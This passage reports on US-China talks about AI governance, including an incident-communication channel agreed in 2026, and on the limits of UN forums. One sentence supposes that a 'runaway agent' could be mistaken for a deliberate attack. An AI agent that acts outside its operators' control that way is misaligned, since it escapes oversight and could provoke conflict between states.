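American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments went further after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which matters after the intrusions of 2026. It doesn't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other. A few days later, the Associated Press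 reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The UN offers a wider forum but has little power over the leading countries. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, it also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can compare their policies there, but the dialogue can't bind them. The Security Council, which Altman and Amodei briefed on 23 September 2026, can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them, just as the Soviet Union could when Baruch presented his plan.
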